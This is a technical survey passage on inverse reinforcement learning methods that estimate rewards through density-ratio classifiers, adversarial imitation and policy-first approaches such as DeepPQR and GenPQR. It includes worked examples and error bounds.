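Density-ratio methods avoid computing Z by comparing single transitions from the expert with single transitions from a reference process. A classifier that can tell the two kinds of transition apart gives an estimate of the ratio of their densities, so these methods don't need a formula for either density.

Suppose an analyst pools N_E expert transitions with N₀ reference transitions and trains a classifier to guess where each one came from. If p_E(x) and p₀(x) are the probabilities of transition x under the two processes, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that x came from the expert:

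log P(expert|x)/P(reference|x) = log p_E(x)/p₀(x) + log(N_E/N₀)

With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible logistic regression converges to these log-odds, and the analyst subtracts the known constant. For example, if a transition is four times as common under the expert and the pool has ten reference transitions for every expert one, its log-odds are log 0.4, or −0.92. Subtracting the constant, log 0.1, gives 1.39, which is log 4.

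### An agent that pays to leave its passive dynamics

The log ratio is only useful for IRL if it has a known relation to the reward. Linearly solvable decision processes provide one. In these models, a system left alone moves from s to s′ with probability p₀(s′|s). These are its passive dynamics, such as the swinging of a pendulum without a motor. The agent may impose any other distribution p(·|s) over the states that the passive dynamics can reach. It receives a reward r(s) and pays a cost equal to the KL divergence of p from p₀. With λ = 1,

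V(s) = r(s) + max over p of Σ p(s′|s) [ γV(s′) − log( p(s′|s)/p₀(s′|s) ) ]

The maximising distribution is a softmax weighted by p₀:

p*(s′|s) = p₀(s′|s) exp(γV(s′)) / Σ_u p₀(u|s) exp(γV(u))

Putting p* back into the first equation gives V(s) = r(s) + log Σ_u p₀(u|s) exp(γV(u)), which is the soft Bellman equation with p₀ as weights. The logarithm of the denominator of p* is therefore V(s) − r(s), and

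log p*(s′|s)/p₀(s′|s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

If the passive dynamics lead to A or B with equal probability and the expert reaches A 80 per cent of the time, the two log ratios are log 1.6 and log 0.4. The terms r(s) and V(s) are the same in both, so the difference between the log ratios, 1.39, equals γ(V(A) − V(B)). Comparisons like this determine the values up to a constant, and the rewards follow from the values.

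*Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010) describes the cost and value functions as uniquely defined by the expert's behaviour. This is true up to a constant, provided that comparisons between next states reachable from the same state link all the states. If a system alternates between A and B whatever the agent does, the log ratio is always zero and any rewards for A and B fit. The near-uniqueness also depends on the model's assumptions that the reward depends only on the state and that the penalty for effort is exactly the KL divergence.

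Their own method needs no classifier because it takes the passive dynamics as known. It finds the value function that maximises the likelihood of the expert's transitions, which is a convex problem, and then computes the cost from the values with an explicit formula. They also show that the 2008 maximum entropy model inverts the same kind of process, with uniform passive dynamics. On a gridworld, that model's algorithm took about 20 times as long to reach the same result.

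The gridworld was an ordinary decision process with separate actions, so the linearly solvable model was only an approximation to it. The inferred policy's cost was 6 per cent higher than the optimal policy's on the smallest grid reported and 0.3 per cent higher on the largest. These figures contain no sampling error, because the method was given the exact visit frequencies. In a pendulum task with 12,000 sampled transitions, a version that stored a separate value for each state did "quite poorly". Ten Gaussian basis functions fitted to the data recovered the value function fairly accurately.

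### Uchibe's two classifiers

Uchibe (2017), in *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression*, replaces the known passive dynamics with a sample of baseline transitions. A classifier that sees pairs (s,s′) estimates a joint ratio, which also reflects how often each process visits s:

log p_E(s,s′)/p₀(s,s′) = log p_E(s)/p₀(s) + r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

The method therefore trains one classifier on states alone to estimate the first term on the right. A second classifier adds the outputs of a reward network and a value network to that term, and logistic regression fits both networks. The method never solves a control problem. The paper's formula includes a constant to correct for unequal sample sizes. This is a mistake, because the loss averages each class separately and so already removes the constant, but it does no harm because the constant cancels between the two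 classifiers.

The first experiments used six Atari games and 1.5 million frames of play by three people. For each recorded state, Uchibe took a uniformly random action and recorded the next state as the baseline transition. The expert and baseline data then contain the same starting states, so the method needs only the second classifier. The ratio is also bounded, because a random player picks each of |A| actions with probability 1/|A|, so no next state can be more than |A| times as likely under the expert as under the random player. With 18 actions, the log ratio never exceeds 2.9. Collecting the baseline this way requires a simulator that can return to any recorded state, which Uchibe acknowledges is not always possible in real applications.

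In all six games, agents learned best when they started from the estimated values and trained on the game's own score. Agents trained on the estimated reward ended with lower scores, though in two games those that also started from the estimated values slightly outscored the human players. Path-integral IRL did extremely poorly. These results support the value estimates more strongly than the reward estimates.

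The second test was the board game Reversi, with 100,000 transitions from the winners of games between three fixed players and 100,000 from games between random players. Estimating the reward took about 4.5 hours, compared with 38.5 hours for Wulfmeier and colleagues' method, which has an inner loop, and 1.7 hours for path-integral IRL. Agents trained on the estimated reward won about as often as those trained on the reward from Wulfmeier and colleagues' method. Agents learned fastest and won most often when trained on the estimated reward together with the estimated values. They did better than agents trained on the true reward, which is nonzero only at the end of a game. Uchibe suggests that the estimated rewards helped because they give information at every move.

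Win rates and learning speed don't measure the error in a reward. Uchibe names a major limitation that bears more directly on this error, which is that the estimates depend severely on the choice of baseline data. Suppose the expert goes left at a fork 80 per cent of the time. If the baseline goes left half the time, γ times the estimated advantage of the left side is log 4, or 1.39. If the baseline goes left 80 per cent of the time, it is zero, and at 90 per cent it is −0.81. The demonstrations are the same in all three cases, so more of them would not show which estimate is right. The estimate has a clear meaning only if the baseline is what the agent would do without effort.

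Later work changed the reference or the classifier. *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (Uchibe and Doya, 2021) combines reward estimation and policy learning in one method that minimises a reverse KL divergence. *Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial One-Class Classification* (Kishikawa and Arai, 2021) combines Uchibe's method with a classifier designed to recognise a single class.

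### The learner's own policy as the reference

Adversarial methods take the reference transitions from a policy that trains alongside the classifier. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016), a classifier called the discriminator separates the expert's state-action pairs from the policy's, and the policy trains to make its pairs look like the expert's. When the policy succeeds, each pair is as common in its data as in the expert's. The discriminator then outputs 0.5 for every pair, so the final log ratio is zero and gives no information about the reward. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) notes that Ho and Ermon deliberately bypass the reward and do not analyse it.

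Building the policy's known density into the discriminator can preserve the reward. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) does this for whole trajectories, with

D(τ) = (exp(R(τ))/Z) / ( exp(R(τ))/Z + q(τ) )

where q is the density of the policy's trajectories. The log-odds are R(τ) − log Z − log q(τ), so the classifier learns log Z as an ordinary bias term. The paper proves that the best bias equals the importance-sampling estimate of Z in guided cost learning, and that the gradient for R is the same too. Calling the fit a classifier therefore doesn't remove the trajectory-level sampling problem. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried this version on four simulated control tasks and found it ineffective on all but the simplest.

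Their alternative, adversarial IRL, classifies single steps:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / ( exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s) )

The log-odds are f(s,a) − log π(a|s), and the policy trains on exactly this quantity as its reward. Maximising it means maximising f plus an entropy bonus. (The background section of the paper prints the policy's reward with the opposite sign, but its algorithm has the correct one.)

The single-step version loses a useful property of the trajectory version. There, the best R does not depend on q, because q is the complete density of what the policy produces. Here π(a|s) is only the density of the action. The full ratio also includes d_E(s)/d_π(s), the expert's frequency of visits to s divided by the policy's, so for a fixed policy the best f is

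f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log d_E(s)/d_π(s)

where π_E is the expert's policy. If the expert visits a state ten times as often as the current policy does, f is higher by 2.3 for every action there. Uchibe's state classifier estimates this term, while adversarial IRL relies on the policy's convergence to remove it. Until then, f is partly a record of where the policy has yet to go, and it changes whenever the policy does.

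### When f is the reward

At convergence f equals log π_E(a|s), the compatible reward with a value function of zero everywhere. It reproduces the expert's behaviour in the training environment but is no more informative than the expert's policy. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward for the state and a difference in potential:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Gleave and Toyer set out conditions under which g equals the true reward up to a constant and h equals the value function up to another constant. The true reward must depend only on the state, transitions must be deterministic, training must reach a global optimum, and the dynamics must be decomposable. Dynamics are decomposable if a chain of links connects every pair of states, where two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state.

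A gridworld where every move goes to a neighbouring cell fails the last condition. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move changes colour, so one could raise the reward of every white cell without affecting behaviour. Adding an action that stays in place makes the gridworld meet the condition. Fu and colleagues assert that all their test environments meet it, but Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard robot simulations and Atari games do. The theorem also doesn't establish that training reaches the global optimum.

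Random transitions cause a bias that remains even with unlimited data. Suppose action a leads to state A 90 per cent of the time and to state B otherwise, action b does the reverse, and the expert chooses action a 80 per cent of the time. The soft-optimal model then implies γ(V(A) − V(B)) = (log 4)/0.8 ≈ 1.73. But f depends on the action only through the next state, and either action can lead to either state. If the policy already matches the expert and no other state constrains h, the best-fitting discriminator gives γ(h(A) − h(B)) ≈ 0.95, which is 45 per cent too low.

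Fu and colleagues tested whether learned rewards transfer to changed environments. In one task a maze wall moved, and in the other a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. They trained an agent from scratch on each learned reward and scored it under the true reward, averaging over five runs.

| Source of the new behaviour | Maze | Disabled robot |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL, reward depends on the state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
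| Adversarial IRL, reward depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL's policy, reused without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The state-only reward was nearly as good as the true reward in the maze. On the robot it was much worse than the true reward but still better than every alternative. Restricting the reward to states lowers performance if the true reward also depends on actions. On the original version of a running task, the state-only method scored 892 and the unrestricted method scored 1,840. The unrestricted method did about as well as GAIL on all four original tasks, so good imitation is not evidence that a method has found a transferable reward.

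### Ratios of visits from stored data

Adversarial methods have to run the policy to collect reference transitions. Offline methods avoid this with an identity about visits. Let d_π(s,a) be the discounted frequency with which policy π visits s and takes a. For any function ν(s,a),

E over d_π of [ ν(s,a) − γν(s′,a′) ] = (1−γ) E[ ν(s₀,a₀) ]

where π chooses both a′ and a₀. The left side is an average over states the policy would visit, and the right side needs only starting states. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson used this in 2020 in a method called ValueDICE. They write the log ratio of the policy's visits to the expert's as ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s′,a′)]. The identity then removes the only term in their objective that would have required running the policy.

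ValueDICE returns a policy. Its log ratio isn't a reward estimate because, as with GAIL, it becomes constant once the policy matches the expert. In 2022, Li, Xu, Yu and Luo re-examined ValueDICE's reported advantage over behaviour cloning, which fits the expert's actions by supervised learning. They showed that ValueDICE can reduce to behaviour cloning when it has only the expert's data. In their experiments, behaviour cloning with weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, nearly matched the expert, as ValueDICE did. ValueDICE failed when they gave it only some of the steps from each trajectory. Expert data contain little evidence about what follows actions the expert never took, and rewriting the objective doesn't add any.

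### Two samples that almost never overlap

The ratio is hardest to estimate when the expert and the reference behave very differently. For example, suppose 1,000 reference points are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and 1,000 expert points from one with mean 8 and the same variance. The true log ratio is 8x − 32, which is linear in x, so logistic regression can represent it exactly.

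In more than 99 per cent of such datasets, the largest reference point lies below the smallest expert point. Any threshold between them classifies all 2,000 points correctly, and a steeper slope always raises the probability the classifier gives to the correct labels, so the likelihood has no maximum. Under gradient descent, the slope grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. It does not slow down particularly at 8, and it keeps growing until training stops. The fitted reward and value differences grow with it.

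Slopes that are too low are almost as hard to rule out. With the threshold at 4, the expected log-loss summed over all 2,000 points is 0.19 at the true slope and 0.39 at half the true slope. This difference of 0.2 in log-likelihood is negligible evidence against the lower slope. Held-out data hardly help, because a new sample of the same size has only a 6 per cent chance of containing a point on the wrong side of the threshold. A single classifier would need about 260,000 points from each distribution to estimate the slope with a standard error of 10 per cent.

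In this example, even the true ratio would fail a test that averages the ratio over held-out reference points and checks that the result is close to one. Its expected value under the reference is exactly one, but nearly all of that comes from points near 8, which the reference produces about once in 10¹⁵ draws. On a typical sample, the average is therefore below 0.001.

Large neural networks can separate samples that overlap much more than these. When states are high-dimensional, as camera images are, a network can tell any two finite datasets apart by some incidental difference. Accuracy is then a poor measure of how well the classifier estimates the ratio. A classifier that assigns a probability of 0.999 to an expert transition and one that assigns 0.99999 both classify it correctly, but their log ratios are 6.9 and 11.5.

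### Refitting the ratio as the policy improves

Adversarial training eases the overlap problem as it proceeds. If the policy's distribution in the example moved from a mean of 0 to a mean of 6, the slope left to estimate would be 2. When the policy matches the expert, the log-odds are zero, and f is the known log π plus a small correction. Sampling error remains and, as with a sampled Z, the reference data add their own noise. Running the policy longer reduces that noise, but only more demonstrations can reduce the noise from the expert's data.

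The correction is also available only where there are data. If neither the expert nor the policy takes an action, the discriminator has no examples of it, so f can have any value there. A new agent trained on f may find such an action and exploit it.

The changing classifier also complicates the theory. Gleave and Toyer prove that the discriminator's gradient matches the maximum entropy gradient if f already equals the soft advantage, Q − V, of the current reward, the policy is optimal for that reward, and there is no discounting. Nothing guarantees that f equals the soft advantage during training, and practitioners routinely use discounting.

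The way episodes end introduces another error. Implementations often stop an episode when a robot falls and treat all later reward as zero. Some choices of discriminator output are positive for every action, which rewards the policy for staying upright whatever the demonstrations contain. Others are always negative, which rewards ending the episode early. Gleave and Toyer cite an experiment where a constant positive reward until termination was enough to produce seemingly competent hopping, and they recommend comparing algorithms on episodes of fixed length. For the same reason, the constant log(N_E/N₀) and the unknown constant in g are harmless only if behaviour can't affect episode length.

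### What the finite-sample theorems bound

For a fixed reference sample, a short calculation relates the classifier's loss to the error in the ratio. If the true and fitted log-odds both lie between −B and B, then, averaged over the pooled data,

mean squared error of the log ratio ≤ 8 e^B × (excess log-loss)

where the excess is measured against the best possible classifier. A correctly specified logistic regression with d parameters has an expected excess of about d/(2N) on N pooled transitions, so 100 parameters and 50,000 transitions give 0.001. The root-mean-square error in the log ratio is then at most 0.24 for B = 2, but the limit rises to 1.1 for B = 5 and to 13 for B = 10. The bound is pessimistic, but the exponential factor reflects the real difficulty in the separable example.

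Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan proved convergence rates for a related family of ratio estimators in 2010. Their theorem bounds the error in the ratio when the ratio lies between two positive constants and the estimator is the exact minimiser for two fixed samples. It therefore does not cover a partly trained network or a reference distribution that changes.

A small error in the ratio can still become a large error in the reward. In the linearly solvable model, the estimated difference in value between two linked states can be wrong by 2e/γ even if every log ratio is within e of the truth. These errors can add up along a chain of links. In a corridor of 51 cells where the agent can stay or move one cell either way, 25 links separate the two ends, so errors of 0.1 in the log ratios can become an error of 5/γ in the value difference between the ends. This buildup is mainly a risk when the errors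 are systematic, for example because a slope is too steep, since random errors would mostly cancel.

Most theory for adversarial imitation concerns the policy. Xu, Li and Yu showed in 2020 that the value lost by GAIL's policy grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ), while their bound for behaviour cloning grows with the square of 1/(1−γ). Their bound for GAIL takes the remaining optimisation error as given and does not limit the error in a reward. In the same year, Chen and colleagues proved that GAIL generalises from finite demonstrations if the class of reward functions is not too rich, but they too bound a distance between the behaviour of two policies. They also proved that alternating updates converge to a stationary point, but only for rewards built from kernel functions.

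Fu and colleagues' recovery theorem does concern the reward, but it assumes exact optimality and does not give the number of demonstrations required. Belomestny and colleagues' bounds apply to their two-step procedure, not to a ratio estimated by a classifier. None of these results bounds the reward error of deep networks trained in alternation.

### Keeping the ratio finite

The simplest remedy is to limit the classifier's output. In the example with means of 0 and 8, capping the log ratio at 10 stops it from growing without limit. But the true log ratio exceeds 10 at every point above 5.25, so 99.7 per cent of the expert's points get the same score. A cap can keep policy training stable, but it removes the differences between good states that a reward is supposed to describe.

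A penalty on the slope b also restores a finite answer, and Uchibe's loss includes such a penalty on the network weights. In the example, with the threshold fixed at 4, adding b²/2 to the summed log-loss gives a slope of about 2.6, and a tenth of that penalty gives about 3.7. An even smaller penalty would give 8, but the data contain almost no information about which one. If changing the penalty changes the fitted reward this much, the penalty is determining the reward's scale.

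Intermediate distributions work much better in this example. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) proposed building a sequence of samples between the two originals and fitting one classifier to each neighbouring pair. An intermediate point can be the sum of α times an expert point and √(1−α²) times a reference point. In this example, such points follow a normal distribution with mean 8α and variance 1, so α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 give three distributions with means 2, 4 and 6. Each of the four classifiers then estimates a slope of only 2. If each classifier gets 1,000 fresh points on each side, each slope has a standard error of 0.087, and their sum has a standard error of 0.17 around the true value of 8. A single classifier would need about 11 million points for the same accuracy.

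The example favours this method because every log ratio is a straight line. The classifier for the means 0 and 2 has to score expert points near 8, far from anything in its training data. A linear classifier extrapolates correctly there, but a neural network may not. Reusing the same original points for all four classifiers would make their errors dependent on each other.

For adversarial training, the usual remedy is to regularise the discriminator, for instance by penalising steep gradients. In 2021, Orsini and colleagues trained over 500,000 agents to compare more than 50 design choices. They found that general-purpose regularisers such as dropout and weight decay often did as well as penalties designed for adversarial networks. They measured the policy's performance, so the comparison does not establish which regulariser distorts a reward least.

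Uchibe's Atari design is probably the safest choice when the analyst controls the reference data, because taking random actions from the expert's states bounds the density ratio before training begins. Refitting with a second plausible reference dataset then shows how much of the estimated reward comes from the demonstrations and how much from the choice of reference.

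## Estimating the policy first and the reward second

A classifier can also estimate the expert's policy by learning to predict the action from the state. This doesn't require reference data or solving a control problem. The fitted probabilities give a provisional reward, λ log π(a|s), which is the compatible reward with f = 0. Converting it to the compatible reward that meets a chosen normalisation only requires solving a linear equation.

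### Values from choice probabilities

The softmax policy implies V(s) = Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) for every action a, so a single action is enough to work out the value of a state. Suppose the analyst knows the reward g(s) of one action a₀, such as doing nothing. Economists and IRL researchers call it the anchor action. Then

V(s) = g(s) − λ log π(a₀|s) + γ E[V(s′) | s,a₀]

This equation has no log-sum-exp and is linear in V. Its solution is what an agent would collect by taking a₀ for ever and receiving g − λ log π(a₀|s) at each step. The reward of every other action follows from the formula for compatible rewards, with V in place of f:

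R(s,a) = V(s) + λ log π(a|s) − γ E[V(s′) | s,a]

In the two-room example from the first section, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, suppose the agent now stays with probability 0.8 when in A and 0.5 when in B. If staying earns nothing, V(A) = −log 0.8 / 0.1 = 2.23 and V(B) = −log 0.5 / 0.1 = 6.93. Crossing from A to B has a reward of 2.23 + log 0.2 − 0.9 × 6.93 = −5.62, and crossing back has a reward of 4.23.

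Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, developed the idea to reduce the computation needed to estimate economic models. They wrote the expected future utility of each option as a function of the choice probabilities, and estimated those probabilities from how often people in the same or similar states chose each option. They proved that the parameter estimates converge to the true values and are approximately normal in large samples, and applied the method to parents' contraceptive choices. Hotz, Miller and colleagues (1994), in *A simulation estimator for dynamic models of discrete choice*, used simulation to extend the method to problems with no final state.

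Skipping the inner loop saves a lot of computation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami et al., 2021) compares the Hotz–Miller method with maximum causal entropy IRL, which it shows is equivalent to Rust's nested fixed point algorithm. The Hotz–Miller method values each state as if the expert's estimated policy continued forever, so it computes the expected future visits only once. On a 64 × 64 version of Objectworld, it took 104 seconds, compared with 10,699 seconds for maximum causal entropy IRL.

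Estimating the policy first saves computation but can reduce accuracy when demonstrations are few. In a gridworld whose reward had only three features (path, obstacle and goal), maximum causal entropy IRL did well with few trajectories and the Hotz–Miller method did badly. Maximum causal entropy IRL uses the demonstrations only to estimate average feature counts, and a few paths that avoid obstacles are enough for that. The Hotz–Miller method needs action probabilities in every state that matters, including states that rarely appear in the data. With more demonstrations, the two methods performed similarly. On a car-control task where every state had its own feature, they also performed similarly, and were equally bad with little data.

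A compromise is to repeat the procedure, using the policy from each fit to compute the values for the next. Sanghvi and colleagues report that this usually takes fewer than ten rounds and converges to the full solution if the first policy estimate is close enough. The repeated procedure took 341 seconds on the large Objectworld.

### DeepPQR and its anchor action

*Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) adapted the approach to neural networks and continuous states. PQR stands for policy, Q and reward, in the order the method estimates them.

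1. Estimate the policy. They used adversarial IRL and ignored its reward, though any method that returns probabilities will do.
2. Estimate Q for the anchor action by repeated regression, using only the transitions where the expert took that action. The Q of every other action follows from the log ratio of its probability to the anchor's.
3. Fit another regression that predicts the next state's value from the current state and action, multiply it by γ and subtract it from Q.

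If the policy and the transition law are known exactly, the result is the true reward. Unlike the recovery theorem for adversarial IRL, this holds with random transitions and with rewards that depend on the action.

For estimated quantities, Geng and colleagues bound the average reward error by 2λε/(1−γ) plus terms that depend on the networks' regression errors and the number of sweeps. Here ε is the largest error in log π over all states and actions. It is hard to control because a classifier can be accurate almost everywhere and still be far off for one rare action in one unusual state.

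Their application modelled airlines choosing which of 1,770 US city pairs to serve, with staying out of a market as the anchor. American Airlines' five most rewarding markets all involved Dallas, its largest hub, which is plausible. Raising the number of non-stop competitors in the model from five to nine made most airlines less likely to enter, but made American more likely to. The suspected cause is a confounder, something that attracts both American and its rivals to a market and is missing from the data. Even an exact solution of the linear equation would attribute such an attraction to the competitors.

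### GenPQR

DeepPQR works poorly when the anchor is rare, since its second step discards every other transition. Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut removed this restriction in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), which they have since revised. Their method, GenPQR, replaces the anchor with any known average of the rewards in each state:

Σₐ μ(a|s) R(s,a) = g(s)

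The weights μ(·|s) add up to one, so they also define a policy. If μ puts all its weight on one action, that action is the anchor. With λ = 1, the steps are:

1. Fit a classifier and set û(s,a) = log π̂(a|s).
2. Solve Q(s,a) = û(s,a) − g(s) + γ E[ Σ_b μ(b|s′) Q(s′,b) | s,a ].
3. Return R̂(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ_b μ(b|s) Q(s,b) + g(s).

The equation in step 2 is the Bellman equation for an agent that follows μ and receives reward û − g, so any method for evaluating a fixed policy from stored data can solve it. Fitted Q-evaluation starts from Q = 0, computes the right-hand side at every recorded transition, whatever action the expert took, and regresses the results on the state and action. It repeats this K times with the new Q. Step 3 needs no further regression.

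The number of sweeps matters here, as it does for soft value iteration. In the two-room example with staying as the anchor, eight sweeps starting from zero give a reward of 2.21 for crossing from B, about half the correct 4.23.

### Which normalisation to choose

The agent in the two rooms has one policy, but its reward depends heavily on the normalisation. The last row of the table uses the least-squares condition of Belomestny and colleagues, which selects the compatible reward with the smallest average square over the expert's visits.

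| Condition | Stay in A | Cross from A | Stay in B | Cross from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying earns zero | 0 | −5.62 | 0 | 4.23 |
| Rewards average zero under the expert's policy | 0.32 | −1.30 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| Rewards average zero with equal weights | 0.59 | −0.59 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Least squares | 0.34 | −0.65 | −0.17 | −0.56 |

Crossing from B looks very attractive in the first row and unattractive in the last. An agent with γ = 0 would cross from B 99, 56, 45 and 40 per cent of the time under the four rewards.

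*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that all compatible rewards give the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition law and the discount factor stay the same. Someone who wants only to compare two policies in the expert's own environment can therefore use log π̂ as the reward and skip the second step. A normalisation is needed when the environment or the discount factor changes, or to interpret the rewards themselves.

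An anchor is the easiest condition to explain, but it can be badly wrong. Suppose the agent pays a rent of 1 per step to stay in B, and the analyst doesn't know about it. The true reward for crossing from A is then 3.38 instead of −5.62, and for crossing from B it is −5.77 instead of 4.23. A mistake of 1 in the anchor has changed both signs because the assumed value of B omits the rent for every future step. The demonstrations cannot reveal this mistake, since they are compatible with both sets of rewards.

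Equal weights avoid singling out one action, but a reward of zero then has no natural meaning, and adding a near-duplicate of one action to the list changes the reward of every action. Weighting by the expert's policy keeps the weight on actions that appear in the data. The function g must then equal the expert's average reward in each state, which an analyst could estimate from separate records of outcomes. The anchor action can also vary with the state. In medicine, it could be the standard treatment for each condition, with its reward set from historical outcomes.

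### The finite-sample bound for GenPQR

The bound concerns the root-mean-square error of the reward, weighted by how often the expert visits each state and takes each action. In slightly simplified form, it is

√C_μ × [ √C γ^K e₀ + κ (ε_F + ρ_Q) + √(2/p) (1 + κ + γ√C/(1−γ)) ρ_π ]

with κ = 1 + γ√C/(1−γ). The three terms inside the bracket have separate causes:

- **Iteration.** The starting error of fitted Q-evaluation is e₀, and K sweeps shrink it by γ^K. At γ = 0.95 with a smallest action probability of 0.01, e₀ can be as large as 92 when g = 0, and about 180 sweeps bring this term down to 0.01.
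- **Regression.** The statistical error of one regression is ρ_Q. The other part, ε_F, is how badly the chosen family of functions can represent one exact update of its own members, and it remains however much data there is.
- **Policy error.** The square root of the average KL divergence of the true policy from the estimated one is at most ρ_π. The smallest probability that either policy gives to any action is p.

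The constants C_μ and C measure coverage. C_μ is the largest ratio of μ(a|s) to the expert's π(a|s), so if the expert takes the anchor action only 1 per cent of the time in some state, C_μ is at least 100. C also compares the states in the data with the states that an agent following μ would visit in the long run. With a do-nothing anchor, C can be very large or infinite, which makes the bound useless. For example, a car whose driver never steers soon leaves the road and stays off it, while the demonstrations consist of cars on the road.

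With ideal coverage both constants equal 1. At γ = 0.95, κ is 20 and the bracket in the policy term is 1 + 20 + 19 = 40. With p = 0.01, √(2/p) is 14.14, so the bound multiplies the policy error by about 566. A policy with ten parameters has an error of roughly √(10/n) after n transitions, ignoring constants and logarithms. Reducing the reward error to 0.1 would then take

n = 10 × (566/0.1)² ≈ 320 million transitions

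If the policy puts its weight on an anchor action that the expert takes at least 20 per cent of the time, and the states remain perfectly covered, the multiplier rises to about 2,750 and the data requirement grows by a factor of 24.

These figures are guarantees for the worst case the assumptions allow, not forecasts. The factor √(2/p) covers classifiers that are badly wrong about rare actions. For a classifier close to the truth, the KL divergence is about half the mean squared error in log π, so the factor drops from 14.14 to √2 and the requirement falls to 3.2 million.

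The factor of 40 is also pessimistic when coverage is ideal, because μ is then the expert's own policy. The error in log π̂, averaged over the expert's actions, equals the KL divergence, which is tiny when the classifier is good, so little error accumulates over time. If step 2 is exact, a few thousand transitions would probably be enough for a correctly specified ten-parameter policy. An anchor action lacks this advantage, because the errors add up if the classifier overestimates that action's probability everywhere along a path.

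The factor of 40 equals 2/(1−γ), the multiplier in DeepPQR's bound at the same temperature, so GenPQR's theory doesn't reduce the amplification. It improves on DeepPQR's bound by replacing the worst-case policy error with an average error that likelihood-based classifiers are designed to keep small, but this adds a factor of √(2/p).

### Simulated tests

The experiments used a version of DeepPQR's simulated environment, with five-dimensional states, five actions, γ = 0.9 and ten-step trajectories. Both methods received the same policy estimate from adversarial IRL. The table gives the mean squared error of the reward, with 95 per cent intervals over 100 random seeds.

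| Demonstrations | Anchor transitions | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 trajectories, rare anchor | 311 | 2.60 ± 0.15 | 0.91 ± 0.11 |
| 1,000 trajectories, rare anchor | 1,559 | 1.48 ± 0.10 | 0.76 ± 0.08 |
| 2,500 trajectories, common anchor | 6,280 | 0.70 ± 0.07 | 0.60 ± 0.06 |

GenPQR's advantage is large when anchor transitions are scarce and small when they are plentiful, as we would expect if the advantage comes from using the other transitions. In the first row, its estimated reward had a correlation of 0.66 with the true reward, so the estimate was useful but far from accurate.

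In another test, the number of actions rose from 5 to 40 while the number of trajectories stayed at 2,500. The number of anchor transitions fell from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's error rose above 4 at 40 actions, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

The choice of estimator within each step mattered about as much as the choice between GenPQR and DeepPQR. With 1,000 trajectories and a common anchor, DeepPQR had an error of 0.79. GenPQR had an error of 0.63 with the adversarial policy estimate and 0.37 with an ordinary classifier, which was also over five times as fast. Replacing the neural network in step 2 with boosted decision trees raised GenPQR's error to 1.07 with either policy estimate.

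A further test, with 20 actions, added a second sample that recorded states and noisy rewards but not actions. This sample supplied g, the average reward in each state, for a normalisation weighted by the expert's policy. With 100 extra trajectories this did no better than the anchor, but with 5,000 the error was 0.210, compared with 0.443 for GenPQR with an anchor and 2.253 for DeepPQR. This is useful to anyone who has such records, but the estimate no longer comes from behaviour alone. Even with the true policy and the true g, the error was 0.097, so nearly half of the 0.210 could come from step 2.

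Two features of the simulations limit how far the results generalize to other problems. Transitions were deterministic except when a trajectory left the allowed region, so the regressions in step 2 had almost no noise to average out. The neural version of fitted Q-evaluation ran only eight sweeps, which at γ = 0.9 can leave 43 per cent of the initial error. Some of the remaining reward error may therefore be truncation error.

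### The least-squares reward

Belomestny and colleagues use the same first step, a penalised maximum-likelihood fit of the policy, but a different normalisation. They choose the function f that minimises the expert's average of

( f(s) + λ log π(a|s) − γ E[f(s′) | s,a] )²

The expression in brackets is the compatible reward R_f, so this is a least-squares problem with a unique solution. Setting the objective's derivative to zero shows that the expert's average reward in each state must equal γ times the average reward of the step that led there. The reward therefore averages zero over all the expert's visits.

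That is harder to defend as a statement about preferences than a zero reward for doing nothing. The least-squares reward also depends on how often the expert visits each state, so it can change when only the traffic between states changes. Its advantage is statistical. Replacing log π with its estimate and solving the least-squares problem amounts to an orthogonal projection, which never makes an error larger. If the transition law and the expert's visit frequencies are known, the squared error of the reward is at most an unspecified constant times

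λ² (log(1/α) + 2) [ Δ + 𝒞 τ/N ]

Here α is the smallest probability that any candidate policy gives to an action, and Δ is the error that remains because the family of policies may not contain the expert's, plus any penalty. The number 𝒞 grows with the complexity of that family, and τ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the current state barely depends on the starting state. The bound has no factor of 1/(1−γ). With α = 0.01, log(1/α) + 2 is 6.6, whereas squaring GenPQR's multiplier gives 320,000. The comparison is uneven, though, because GenPQR's bound also covers unknown transitions.

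For policies without a fixed number of parameters, the rate depends on the number of state dimensions d and the smoothness β of Q, which is roughly how many derivatives it has. Belomestny and colleagues prove that a suitable neural network brings the squared error down in proportion to

N^(−2β/(2β+d))

apart from logarithms. With β = 2 and four dimensions the exponent is −1/2, so halving the squared error takes 4 times the data. In 20 dimensions the exponent is −1/6, and halving it takes 64 times the data. Cutting it to a tenth would take a million times the data.

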